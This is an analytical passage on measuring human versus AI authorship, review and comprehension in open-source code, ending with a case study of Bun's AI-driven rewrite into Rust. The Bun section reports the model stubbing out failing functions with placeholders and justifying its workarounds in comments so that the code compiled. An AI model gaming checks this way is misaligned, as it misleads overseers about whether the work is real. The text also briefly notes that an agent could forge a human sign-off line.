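Daniotti and colleagues used this correction for their estimates. The table applies it to a classifier that flags 24% of commits.

| AI commits flagged (*s*) | Human commits flagged (*f*) | True AI share (*π*) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% |

Researchers could measure *f* on code written before language models, much as Visokay and colleagues did with old webpages. They could measure *s* on commits marked as AI work. Each measurement relies on an assumption that may be false.

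Old code gives the right *f* only if human-written code hasn't changed much since. In Guava, Google's library of basic Java functions, Ji and colleagues' classifier flagged 56.6% of the code in 2021 and 37.7% in 2025. If we use the 2021 figure as *f* and assume that *s* is 80%, the AI share in 2025 comes out as

(37.7 − 56.6) / (80 − 56.6) ≈ −81%

A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Most likely, the project's human-written code changed in a way that made the classifier flag less of it.

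Most marked commits come from Claude Code. Unmarked AI work probably includes more code completion, more text copied from chat windows and more editing by hand, which a classifier is more likely to miss. Using marked commits to measure *s* would then make *s* too high and the estimate of unmarked work too low.

Chauhan and Nur's results on unfamiliar code show how differently these errors affect labels and totals. Their classifier caught 94% of the AI examples but also flagged 24% of the human ones. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 85%, but Chauhan and Nur report 89%, so the rates are better as an illustration than as exact measurements.

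If this classifier were run on 1,000 commits, of which AI wrote 50, it would flag 47 of the AI commits and 228 of the human ones. About five out of six flags would be wrong. The correction would still recover the right total, because 27.5% of all commits would be flagged, and (27.5 − 24) / (94 − 24) is 5%.

Even so, estimating the total requires a very precise value of *f*. Assuming *f* is 22% gives an AI share of about 8%, while assuming it is 26% gives about 2%. The marked share in critical software is only about 5%, so a small error in *f* could make the estimate useless.

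AI companies could make detection easier by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words and symbols that a detector can recognise. Ji and colleagues point out that this requires the companies' cooperation. It also would not help identify AI work in code already published.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, letting them go and catching another batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was presumably about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*.

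Two searches for AI work can replace the two catches. Suppose a search of commit messages finds 600 AI commits, a search of pull request descriptions finds 400, and 120 appear in both. The first search found 120 of the second search's 400 commits, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all AI commits, the total is 600 / 0.3, or 2,000. Robbes and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate how many projects with agents they had missed.

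The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a commit's chance of being on the other. If people who hide one trace tend to hide the other too, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

Capture-recapture can overestimate when the lists overlap too little, as they do for Codex. Codex's marks seldom remain in commits, so Khosravani and Mockus's commit search found almost none of the repositories with Codex pull requests. Capture-recapture would estimate almost 2,300 times as many Codex repositories as the commit search found, which is far too many.

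Even with independent lists, capture-recapture can't count work that leaves no trace. Besides the 2,000 commits in the example, there might be another 3,000 for which programmers copied code from a chat window and told nobody. Neither search could find them, so the lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 2,000.

### Asking the people who made the commits

Developers usually know whether AI helped with their unmarked commits, but most surveys ask instead whether they use AI at all. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 professionals, which Ji and colleagues cite, found that 90% used AI at work. That 90% would include both someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and someone who has agents write everything.

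To estimate AI's share of commits, researchers could draw a random sample and ask each commit's author whether they used AI for it. Suppose they sample 1,000 commits and get replies about 600, with authors reporting AI use in 180 of those (30%). AI's share of the whole sample could then be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 400 commits involved AI, to 58%, if all of them did. If the answers are truthful, the share among all commits lies within that range, give or take about three percentage points for sampling error.

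The 40-point gap equals the share of authors who didn't reply. Asking about 10,000 commits instead would reduce the effect of chance but not the gap. Getting replies about 90% of the commits would shrink the gap to 10 points. Reporting 30% would be simpler, but it would assume that people who ignored the survey use AI as often as those who replied. People who hide their AI use have an obvious reason not to reply, while someone who avoids AI may see no point in answering questions about it.

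Marks can narrow the gap a little. If 40 of the 400 unanswered commits carry accurate AI marks, the lower limit rises from 18% to 22%. The researchers could also ask what the AI did and whether a person read the result, then estimate each meaning of "human-maintained" separately.

False answers are harder to deal with. In a project that bans AI, an author who admits to using it might lose the right to contribute. A statistical technique called *randomized response* protects these authors. Each author secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" regardless.

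Of 600 authors, about 300 will then say "yes" because of the coin. If the researchers receive 390 yeses, the other 90 must have come from the roughly 300 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the authors used AI. A single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it, because only about 180 of the 390 people who said "yes" had used AI.

The calculation is the same as the correction for a classifier. The survey flags everyone who used AI and half of those who didn't. It flags 65% of the authors in total, so the true share is (65 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 30%. Researchers have to estimate a classifier's error rates and may get them badly wrong, but they know the survey's error rates in advance because they chose a coin with known odds.

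The coin protects respondents but adds so much noise that the survey would need about four times as many replies to be as precise as one with direct questions. Someone who has never used AI may also refuse to say "yes" when the coin requires it, which would make the estimate too low. The technique also doesn't correct for authors who don't reply, so with 600 replies out of 1,000 the limits would still be about 18% and 58%. Nobody appears to have used it yet to ask developers about AI.

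### Software without a public record

Outsiders usually cannot sample the commits or classify the code of a bank's payment system or the program that controls a dialysis machine, so they have to rely on what companies choose to report. According to Ji and colleagues, Google stated in 2024 that AI generated 25% of its new code. Microsoft stated in 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in its repositories.

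The two figures have different denominators. If a company's new code makes up a tenth of everything in its repositories, a 25% AI share of the new code is 2.5% of the total. Neither figure measures how much of the AI's code people later rewrote or even read. A company-wide average may also differ greatly from the share in the company's most critical systems.

Daniotti and colleagues found their estimate of about 30% for US contributors "remarkably similar" to the companies' figures. The similarity only weakly supports those figures, because the researchers counted open-source Python functions. Both companies also sell AI coding tools, which gives them a reason to prefer high figures. The companies may still know more than any outside researcher, because they can record what their employees' tools do.

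### Labelling commits and estimating totals

Researchers still can't reliably tell whether an individual unmarked commit was written by a person or an AI agent. A better classifier would help, but some commits contain almost no evidence. If a person and an agent would both fix a bug by changing the same number on the same line, nothing in the code would show which of them did it.

A survey could estimate the total for public software, though, because it needs only a random sample of commits and enough honest replies. A range as narrow as 80 to 90% human would require replies about nine in ten of the sampled commits, which is a lot to ask of overworked volunteers. Fewer replies could still give a useful range. With replies about 70% of the commits and AI use in a tenth of those, the AI share would be between 7% and 37%, which would show that people wrote most of the changes without AI.

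Premise (3) is therefore right about identifying unmarked AI work but too strong about estimating its amount, at least where the code is public. Nobody seems to have done such a survey for critical software, so (4) is true for now. A survey of proprietary software would need the company's permission.

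## What records would show human involvement

A survey depends on what developers remember and choose to admit. Projects could instead record human involvement during the work, and several systems for doing this already existed in 2026. Their designers mostly wanted to stop impostors and the use of stolen passwords, so the records tend to show who had access to a project rather than who wrote or understood its code.

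### Signed commits

Anyone can make a commit under another programmer's name. A *signed* commit guards against this. The programmer's computer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the commit's contents. Other people can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the commit.

A signature on a commit proves control of the signing key, but not who wrote the code. An agent running on the programmer's computer can often use the key too, so 40 commits it makes overnight could all carry the programmer's valid signature. Some hardware keys require a touch for each signature, which would show that someone was present, but not that they had read the code.

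Few people sign their commits with a key of their own. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found signatures on 17.59% of the 5.87 billion commits in World of Code. But GitHub uses its own key to sign the edits and merges that people make on its website. Of the 62.6 million authors in the archive, 50.3% had only a platform's signature on their commits, and 0.74% had a personal key. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found a similar gap in a smaller sample from 2020 to 2024. In that sample, 33% of all commits had a correct signature, but only 9.65% of the commits that users pushed themselves did.

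Signing is free, but the signer has to create a key, protect it and replace it if it is lost. Even a personal key may not identify one person. Mockus examined 32,192 cases in which two apparently different authors had signed with the same key, and found no evidence that they were the same person in about 72% of them.

### Build provenance

Most users download a release, not the repository, and the two may not match. *Build provenance* is a signed record of how a build service turned source code into a release. The best-known standard for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which covers the build service, its instructions and the other software it used. In npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, the signature also identifies the repository and the branch or tag. Without a link between the release and its source, even a perfect record of who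 wrote and read the repository's code might not apply to the code people run.

Provenance doesn't identify a person, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating it as proof of human authority. An autonomous loop that can merge a change and start the build gets the same provenance as a careful maintainer, and so does an attacker who takes over the build process.

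*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages sampled had provenance on at least one release. The samples contain only packages that release regularly, so the share among all packages is probably lower.

Setting up provenance mainly means moving releases to an automated service, which can disadvantage maintainers who publish by hand. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. The cause in 14 cases was semver 6.3.1, a security fix that somebody had published by hand for users of an older version. As a way to record human involvement, this rule is backwards, because a person certainly had a part in the hand-published release.

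### Line-by-line attribution logs

A coding tool can record which lines it wrote as it writes them. Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, has each supported agent report its lines after every edit. When the programmer commits, the extension gathers these reports into a *git note*, a text attached to the commit but stored separately. The note lists which lines came from which agent session. The extension also rewrites the notes after a squash merge, so they can survive an operation that often erases trailers. Git AI lists a few gaps, such as files moved with Git's own command.

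Several companies want a common format. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft from January, labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among its supporters. The draft lets each tool's developers decide where to store the records and what to do with them when branches merge. Adoption was still at an early stage in April, when the consulting firm Thoughtworks published an entry on Agent Trace that reported "early interest". Thoughtworks put both the format and Git AI in its "Assess" category, for technologies worth exploring.

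Git AI's records are weakest on human-written lines, because it labels whatever changes between agent runs as human-written, which would include a function that the programmer pasted from a chat window. Even if all AI use were logged, a tool would still need a rule for edited code. *Tracybot* (2026), a similar tool, compares the old and new versions of an edited block and still credits the AI if their similarity is above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users can change that threshold, and raising it would relabel some AI lines as human even if the code stayed the same.

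A dishonest contributor could delete the note, write a false one or retype the agent's code by hand. Signing the commit would not protect the note, because adding or changing a note does not alter the commit. The *Agent Trace* draft has no field for a signature either.

Logs work much better where one organisation controls the tools. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied 3.52 million changes at a large company, evidently Google, where they all work. Its systems record the origin of each changed byte as programmers write it. By April 2026, AI had generated nearly 70% of the submitted code with a known origin. This figure is much better evidence than a classifier's estimate, but it excludes code of unknown origin and combines code completion with the work of agents. An open-source project can't keep the same records,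 because its contributors choose their own editors and agents.

Logs also take up space, and people may not read them. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to its commits and had AI write readable summaries. The summaries shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so the project's developers recommend keeping full logs of recent work and compressing only the older ones.

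### Sign-offs that only a person may give

A project can accept changes written by an agent but require a person to take responsibility for them. Linux kernel patches need a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Levin's kernel document on AI assistants forbids agents to add this line because only a person can make that certification. But an agent that ignored the rule could add a line identical to a person's.

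npm has a sign-off that is harder to fake. Under *staged publishing*, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a security key. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) made this available to everyone in May and describes it as "proof of presence". It is optional, and it costs the maintainer a minute or so per release. At least some packages use it, because pnpm changed its rule after somebody reported that it had blocked staged releases.

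The approval shows that somebody with the second factor acted, but not that they opened the files. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with a single check, though npm is still rolling this option out. A maintainer might also find a way to give an agent the second factor to automate the whole process.

Requiring two people makes an empty sign-off less likely. The scientific project with the session logs follows a quality standard for nuclear facilities that requires someone other than the author to verify the work. The project treats the person who directed an agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote, so that person can't also be the verifier. Many small libraries have only one active maintainer and could not follow this rule without outside help.

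### Identity checks and vouching

Linux kernel developers check each other's identities through a web of trust. A newcomer needs two existing developers to sign their key, and Konstantin Ryabitsev keeps all the keys in a repository. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* argues that this process takes too much manual work for most projects and reveals who knows whom. The Linux Foundation, LF Decentralized Trust's parent organisation, wanted a replacement after the xz attack, in which someone with an invented identity became a maintainer.

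Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed that replacement in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk at a kernel conference in October. Each developer would hold a *personhood credential*, issued only once to each person. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the holder prove they have one without revealing who they are. They said the software was ready for the kernel project to adopt.

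Other projects rely on people they already know. Vouch, a system that Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, blocks contributions from anyone an existing contributor hasn't vouched for. Hashimoto, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), says each project decides whom to vouch for and why. Projects can also combine their lists, so a newcomer might need to earn trust only once, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains. The system mainly disadvantages newcomers who know nobody. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) favours shared trust signals but warns that they could turn open source into a closed system.

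Both approaches can keep out fake people, but a real person with a valid credential can still submit work done entirely by an agent. A dishonest holder could also lend the credential to someone else. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a well-known contributor may rely heavily on AI while a newcomer may have checked every line. The submitter's identity is therefore weak evidence of how they made a change.

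### The comprehension audit

None of these records shows whether anyone understands the code. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed testing this directly in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They designed the audit for AI laboratories, where agents now write most of the code and the people in charge may approve work they couldn't explain.

Expert auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works. They then choose a *contribution*, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits. The auditors can choose at random or look for warning signs, such as a team that has stopped commenting on its agents' code. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

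The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one of them has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field knows.

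The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, and managers are not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

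Someone could still cram before the meeting or get hidden help from a model. The short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors also look for evidence that the team already understood the work when they approved it. An audit is much harder to fake than a trailer, but it also takes far more time. No laboratory has run a pilot yet, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that one with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and another 150 hours from the laboratory's staff.

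### Audits of volunteer projects

Some of this audit would be easier in open source, where the code and most of the discussion are already public, so auditors would not need special access. Open-source reviewers also already do a small version of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that they take a newcomer's AI-assisted change more seriously if the newcomer can explain its purpose in terms of the project and respond well to comments. But a model can write those replies, which is a good reason to conduct the audit as a live conversation.

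The penalty would have to change, because nobody can order volunteers to stop work the way a laboratory can order its employees, and halting releases of a critical library could delay an urgent security fix. A failed audit could instead lead to an offer of paid help from someone who would learn the code. An audit meant only to measure understanding needs no penalty, and the auditors could publish the overall result without identifying any project.

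Volunteers can also refuse to take part. A laboratory team that misses its meeting has its work put on hold, but a maintainer who ignores the auditors' email faces no penalty. Some contributors use pseudonyms and won't want to appear on a call. Others will have left the project, so the auditors would have to question whoever reviewed or accepted the change.

Volunteers shouldn't have to pay for any of this, and most couldn't. The companies that build products on their libraries would benefit most, but each would still benefit if only the others paid. The money is therefore more likely to come from a foundation that pools companies' contributions or from a government. It should cover the maintainers' time as well as the auditors', because otherwise the audit would add unpaid work for people who are already behind. Bodkin and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on the audited laboratory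 for income. Outside funding would avoid that problem but could create another if the money came from a company that sells coding agents.

### Estimating how much people understand

The pilot's 22 audits would be enough to detect a problem, but not to measure it. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. But if two of them failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%.

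To measure what share of critical software humans understand, researchers would choose a list of packages, collect all the changes merged in a recent period, and draw a random sample. For each sampled change, they would test whether at least one person who wrote, reviewed or accepted it could explain it. They would have to decide in advance how to treat automatic version updates, which possibly nobody has read. They would also have to leave audits prompted by warning signs out of the estimate, because including them would make understanding look rarer than it is.

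Suppose auditors sample 200 changes, complete audits of 150 and pass 120. The share of the sample that would pass is then between 60%, if all 50 unaudited changes would fail, and 85%, if they would all pass. Sampling error widens that range to about 53% to 90%. If everyone had taken part and 80% of the changes had passed, sampling error alone would give a range of about 74% to 86%.

At 45 hours each, 200 audits would take 9,000 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. Auditing a single merged change should take much less time than auditing a laboratory contribution. If each audit took five hours, 200 would take 1,000 hours, about the same as the laboratory pilot.

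Much of that time would go on learning unfamiliar projects, so the researchers might audit four changes in each of 50 projects rather than one in each of 200. This is cheaper but less precise, because changes in the same project tend to pass or fail together. For *m* changes per project, with a correlation of *ρ* between their results, *n* audits are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 audits would be worth about 105, and the margin of error around an 80% result would grow from about 5.5 points to 7.6.

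The estimate would not depend on anyone disclosing AI use, because contributors would face the same questions whether or not they disclosed an agent's work. It would measure the share of changes that someone understands, rather than the share that people wrote. It would therefore include an agent's change that a maintainer could explain, and exclude a person's change if its author had forgotten how it worked and nobody else knew.

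## Whether people still review the code and take part

Nobody has audited open-source projects for understanding in this way, but GitHub records who reviews each pull request and who contributes to each project. In AI software, people still review about the same share of most contributors' changes as in early 2024, although they comment far less per line. Projects that adopt agents seem to keep about as many human contributors as before.

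### Reviews in AI repositories

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin and colleagues also examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they found no marks of AI work, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it at least one formal review within eight weeks of its being opened. This definition excludes reviews by bots but includes approvals by people who did not read the code.

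Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators", though volume was the only criterion. Someone who merges that many is presumably using automation, and by 2026 that could well mean a fleet of agents, but 13 of the accounts were already active in early 2024.

The averages per pull request in this table come from dividing their monthly totals.

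| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person | Lines per reviewed request | Comments per reviewed request | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77% | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, ordinary accounts, no AI mark | 79% | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, ordinary accounts, AI mark | 71% | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 732 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

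People reviewed about 77% of merged pull requests in both periods if we leave out the high-volume accounts. With them included, the rate fell from 76% to 68%. Their share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to about 15%, and people reviewed only a fifth of their requests in June 2026, compared with about half in early 2024. The drop was much smaller in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, where people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' requests.

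Among ordinary accounts, people reviewed AI-marked requests less often than unmarked ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors, so that each core contributor counts equally. With this weighting, both rates were about 78% in June.

Suppose one repository has two core contributors and 900 AI-marked requests, half of them reviewed. Another has 20 core contributors and 100 such requests, 90% of them reviewed. Across all 1,000 requests, the review rate is 54%, which is the share of AI work that a second person has looked at. Weighting each repository's rate by its number of core contributors gives 86%, which is a better guide to how most of the developers work.

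Reviewers also have far more code to read. Among 337 people who contributed regularly in every quarter studied, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, an increase of 183%. The median rose by 202% among those with detected AI use and by 132% among the rest, some of whom were probably using AI undetected.

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, but mostly because pull requests got longer. On ordinary requests without an AI mark, comments per reviewed request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts include generated files and copies of outside code, which reviewers may reasonably skip. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since someone can read a change closely and have nothing to say. Still, a reviewer with 600 lines to read instead of 366, and no more time, will probably read them less carefully.

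AI repositories may be a poor guide to critical infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of their pull requests had traceable AI use, whereas *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found marks of AI use on about 5% of commits. The figures have different denominators, but the selection of AI repositories also favoured AI use because Bodkin and colleagues left out organisations with almost no visible AI work. Many critical libraries are old, change little and have a single maintainer. Such a library may never have had a second person to review changes, so its review rate could have been close to zero long before AI agents were in use.

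Agents' work often gets no outside review in other projects either. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at pull requests that changed both a program and the files that control how it is installed and run. Of those from agents, between 43% and 56% were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. The person who directed the agent may have read the change first. According to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), a single person usually oversees an agent's pull request. That person's reading can count as effective human attention, but nobody else checks it.

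### Who takes part after a project adopts agents

Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, studied 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026 to find out whether agents drive people away. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in projects that adopt an agent with the change in projects that haven't. If adopters go from 20 contributors to 24 while the others go from 20 to 23, the estimated effect of the agent is one extra contributor, because the other three would probably have come anyway. Projects adopted agents at different times, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each group of adopters and averaged the results.

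They found no significant change in the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points straight after adoption and stayed lower. That share can fall without any newcomers leaving. If newcomers open 20 of a project's 100 pull requests and agents then add another 23, the newcomers' share drops from 20% to about 16%, even though they still open 20.

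In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 603 projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't, and found no significant decline in the number of newcomers or in how many stayed. After adoption, Python functions scored about 11% higher on a measure of how hard code is to follow, but this didn't seem to put newcomers off.

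Both studies have to assume that, without agents, adopters would have changed in the same way as the comparison projects. If a project adopts an agent just as it is becoming busier, growth that would have happened anyway might be counted as an effect of the agent. Unmarked AI work can also make the effect of agents look smaller than it is. Xu and colleagues date adoption from a project's first agent configuration file, so a project whose developers use agents without such a file can end up in the comparison group.

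Zhang and colleagues also found that review depth increased by 5.3% after adoption, which seems to contradict the fall in comments that Bodkin and colleagues reported. The findings can both be true because the studies make different comparisons. Bodkin and colleagues compare 2026 with early 2024, and comments per line fell on unmarked requests as well as marked ones. Zhang and colleagues compare adopters with other projects over the same months, so a decline that affected both groups equally would cancel out. For example, if review fell by 40% in projects without agents and by 37% in projects with them, adopters would have 5% more review than expected, but less than before.

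Unmarked pull requests in AI repositories also grew about 65% longer. If a reviewer did 5% more work on each one, the amount of review per line would fall by 36%. Agents could therefore give reviewers more work while each line gets less attention.

That extra work may fall on the same few people. In the projects covered by *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), review was concentrated in a small number of people before AI adoption and remained so afterwards, while the average share of contributors who were active rose from 78.9% to 86.8%.

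### How AI use could reduce maintainers' rewards

While these studies look at agent use by a project's developers, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) looks at agent use by its users. Someone who has an agent build an application may never visit the websites of the libraries it uses, or even learn their names. The maintainers then lose the attention that brings them paid work, customers and a reputation.

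The paper sets this out as an economic model. A developer first pays to build a program without knowing how good it will be. Better programs attract more users, and a few programs attract most users. The developer then releases the program as open source only if the reward from its users would cover the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Developers keep starting projects until the expected profit from releasing one only just covers the cost of building it. They also use existing software to build new software, so a richer supply of libraries lowers the cost of building the next program.

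AI has two opposing effects. It makes libraries easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new programs. But if a share *v* of users work through an agent, and maintainers earn only from the rest, then

reward per user = original reward × (1 − *v*)

Koren and colleagues assume that in the short run developers use AI while ordinary users still deal with projects directly, so only the first effect applies. In the long run, they assume that users turn to agents too. The table shows the new *equilibrium* if 70% of use goes through agents. At that point, nobody gains by starting or releasing one more project. The figures come from the paper's formulas, using its preferred values for the other quantities.

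| Change from an economy without AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages released | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of released packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

The number of packages released falls by exactly as much as the reward, because in this model

packages released = reward per user / (cost of releasing × a constant)

Users are worse off in the long run because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though AI makes each package easier to use.

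Most of this result comes from the assumption that maintainers earn only from direct users. With 70% of use going through agents, building a program becomes about 12% cheaper. Koren and colleagues calculate that this could make up for a fall of about 11% in the reward per user, but under their assumption the reward falls by 70%. To keep as many people starting projects as before, about 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts, or people who use agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share their subscription income with the maintainers of the libraries their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

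The model also assumes that AI doesn't change the cost of releasing and maintaining a package. According to the formula above, if agents halved that cost, the reward could also halve without reducing the number of packages. One of the other inputs is weakly supported because Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of how readily people swap one open-source package for another, so they used a study of how the variety of video games affected console sales.

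There is some evidence that a software project can lose attention and income while its use grows. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling webpages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. That is one company, and other things may have hurt its sales.

Critical libraries could be less exposed than Tailwind. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure packages tend to have many dependents and little direct visibility, so their maintainers may have had little attention to lose. Maintainers whose employers pay for the work also have less reason to stop. Contributor numbers haven't fallen in projects with agents, but this finding doesn't test the model, because it concerns the developers' use of AI and provides little evidence about whether users have stopped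 visiting.

### Reports that take up maintainers' time

AI can also create more work for maintainers. Koren and colleagues cite Daniel Stenberg, who said that 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were "AI-generated slop". Maintainers can't safely ignore a convincing report, because it may be right. To reject a false one, someone has to find the code, try to reproduce the problem and explain why it doesn't exist, work that took curl's volunteers hours.

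None of that work appears in a count of commits, because rejecting a false report changes no code. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for a library and spends four of them checking reports of flaws that don't exist. The volunteer still writes and reviews every change, so the library is entirely human-maintained by the usual measures, but it gets 40% less useful maintenance than before. The human share can stay high even as people get less useful work done.

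Accurate AI reports also take time, though they give the maintainer something to fix. *From Conversation to Contribution* found that projects took longer to resolve issues after adopting AI tools. This could be because they had more reports or pull requests to review, or because developers spent their time on new features.

### Bun, a project that moved openly to machine-written code

Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version himself over about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026, Sumner had an unreleased Claude model translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust.

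*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code, in 1,448 files, into Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to do the translation by hand. Claude took 11 days and made 6,502 commits that added more than a million lines.

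Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He read the guide and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing instances saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. They caught at least one serious memory error in code the Rust compiler had accepted.

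The other main check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million assertions, or individual checks of the program's behaviour. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. At first, 972 test files failed. By 14 May, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

Sumner watched the loops for most of those 11 days and read their output, but he didn't read all the code. At 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take one person about a working year. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the process. For example, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing instances must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.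 He reports that the problem stopped within hours.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the tests had missed the bugs in the Zig version, so they gave little assurance about a million lines that no person had reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the point is good. The tests are strong evidence that the Rust version behaves like the old one, but only where they check it. Rust's own checks cover some of what the tests miss, but programmers can turn some of those checks off by marking code "unsafe". Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, thinks the new version has so much unsafe code that it doesn't deliver the promised safety.

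The new version worked well enough for Claude Code to switch to it on 17 June, and according to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) found a still-unreleased version of Bun in a copy of Claude Code. Other users waited until 20 August, when Bun (2026) announced a stable release with fixes for over 2,900 issues, more than three months after the previous stable release. Another release on 10 October fixed 166 more, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026).

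Agents kept writing most of the code after the translation. Piirainen, a user who had moved all his projects to Bun, counted about 15,800 commits in one month from "robobun", the project's agent account, and 790 from Sumner. Six months earlier, most pull requests had come from people instructing Claude. By August, Sumner said, "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude". That fits the definition of an autonomous loop, at least for writing changes.

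The project seems to have accepted those changes more slowly. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that robobun's open pull requests rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. By August, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all accounts. People may have been holding the changes for review, or the changes may have been waiting for automated tests.

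Agents reviewed the translation of Bun, and in the months after the rewrite they wrote most of its new code. People still chose the goals, designed the process and decided when to release. Few projects could copy this arrangement at the time. Lockwood reports that model use for the translation alone cost $165,000, or about $15,000 a day, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the arrangement could work. Bun's agents also mostly use their own account, so outsiders can see how much they do.

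## Whether it matters who maintains the code

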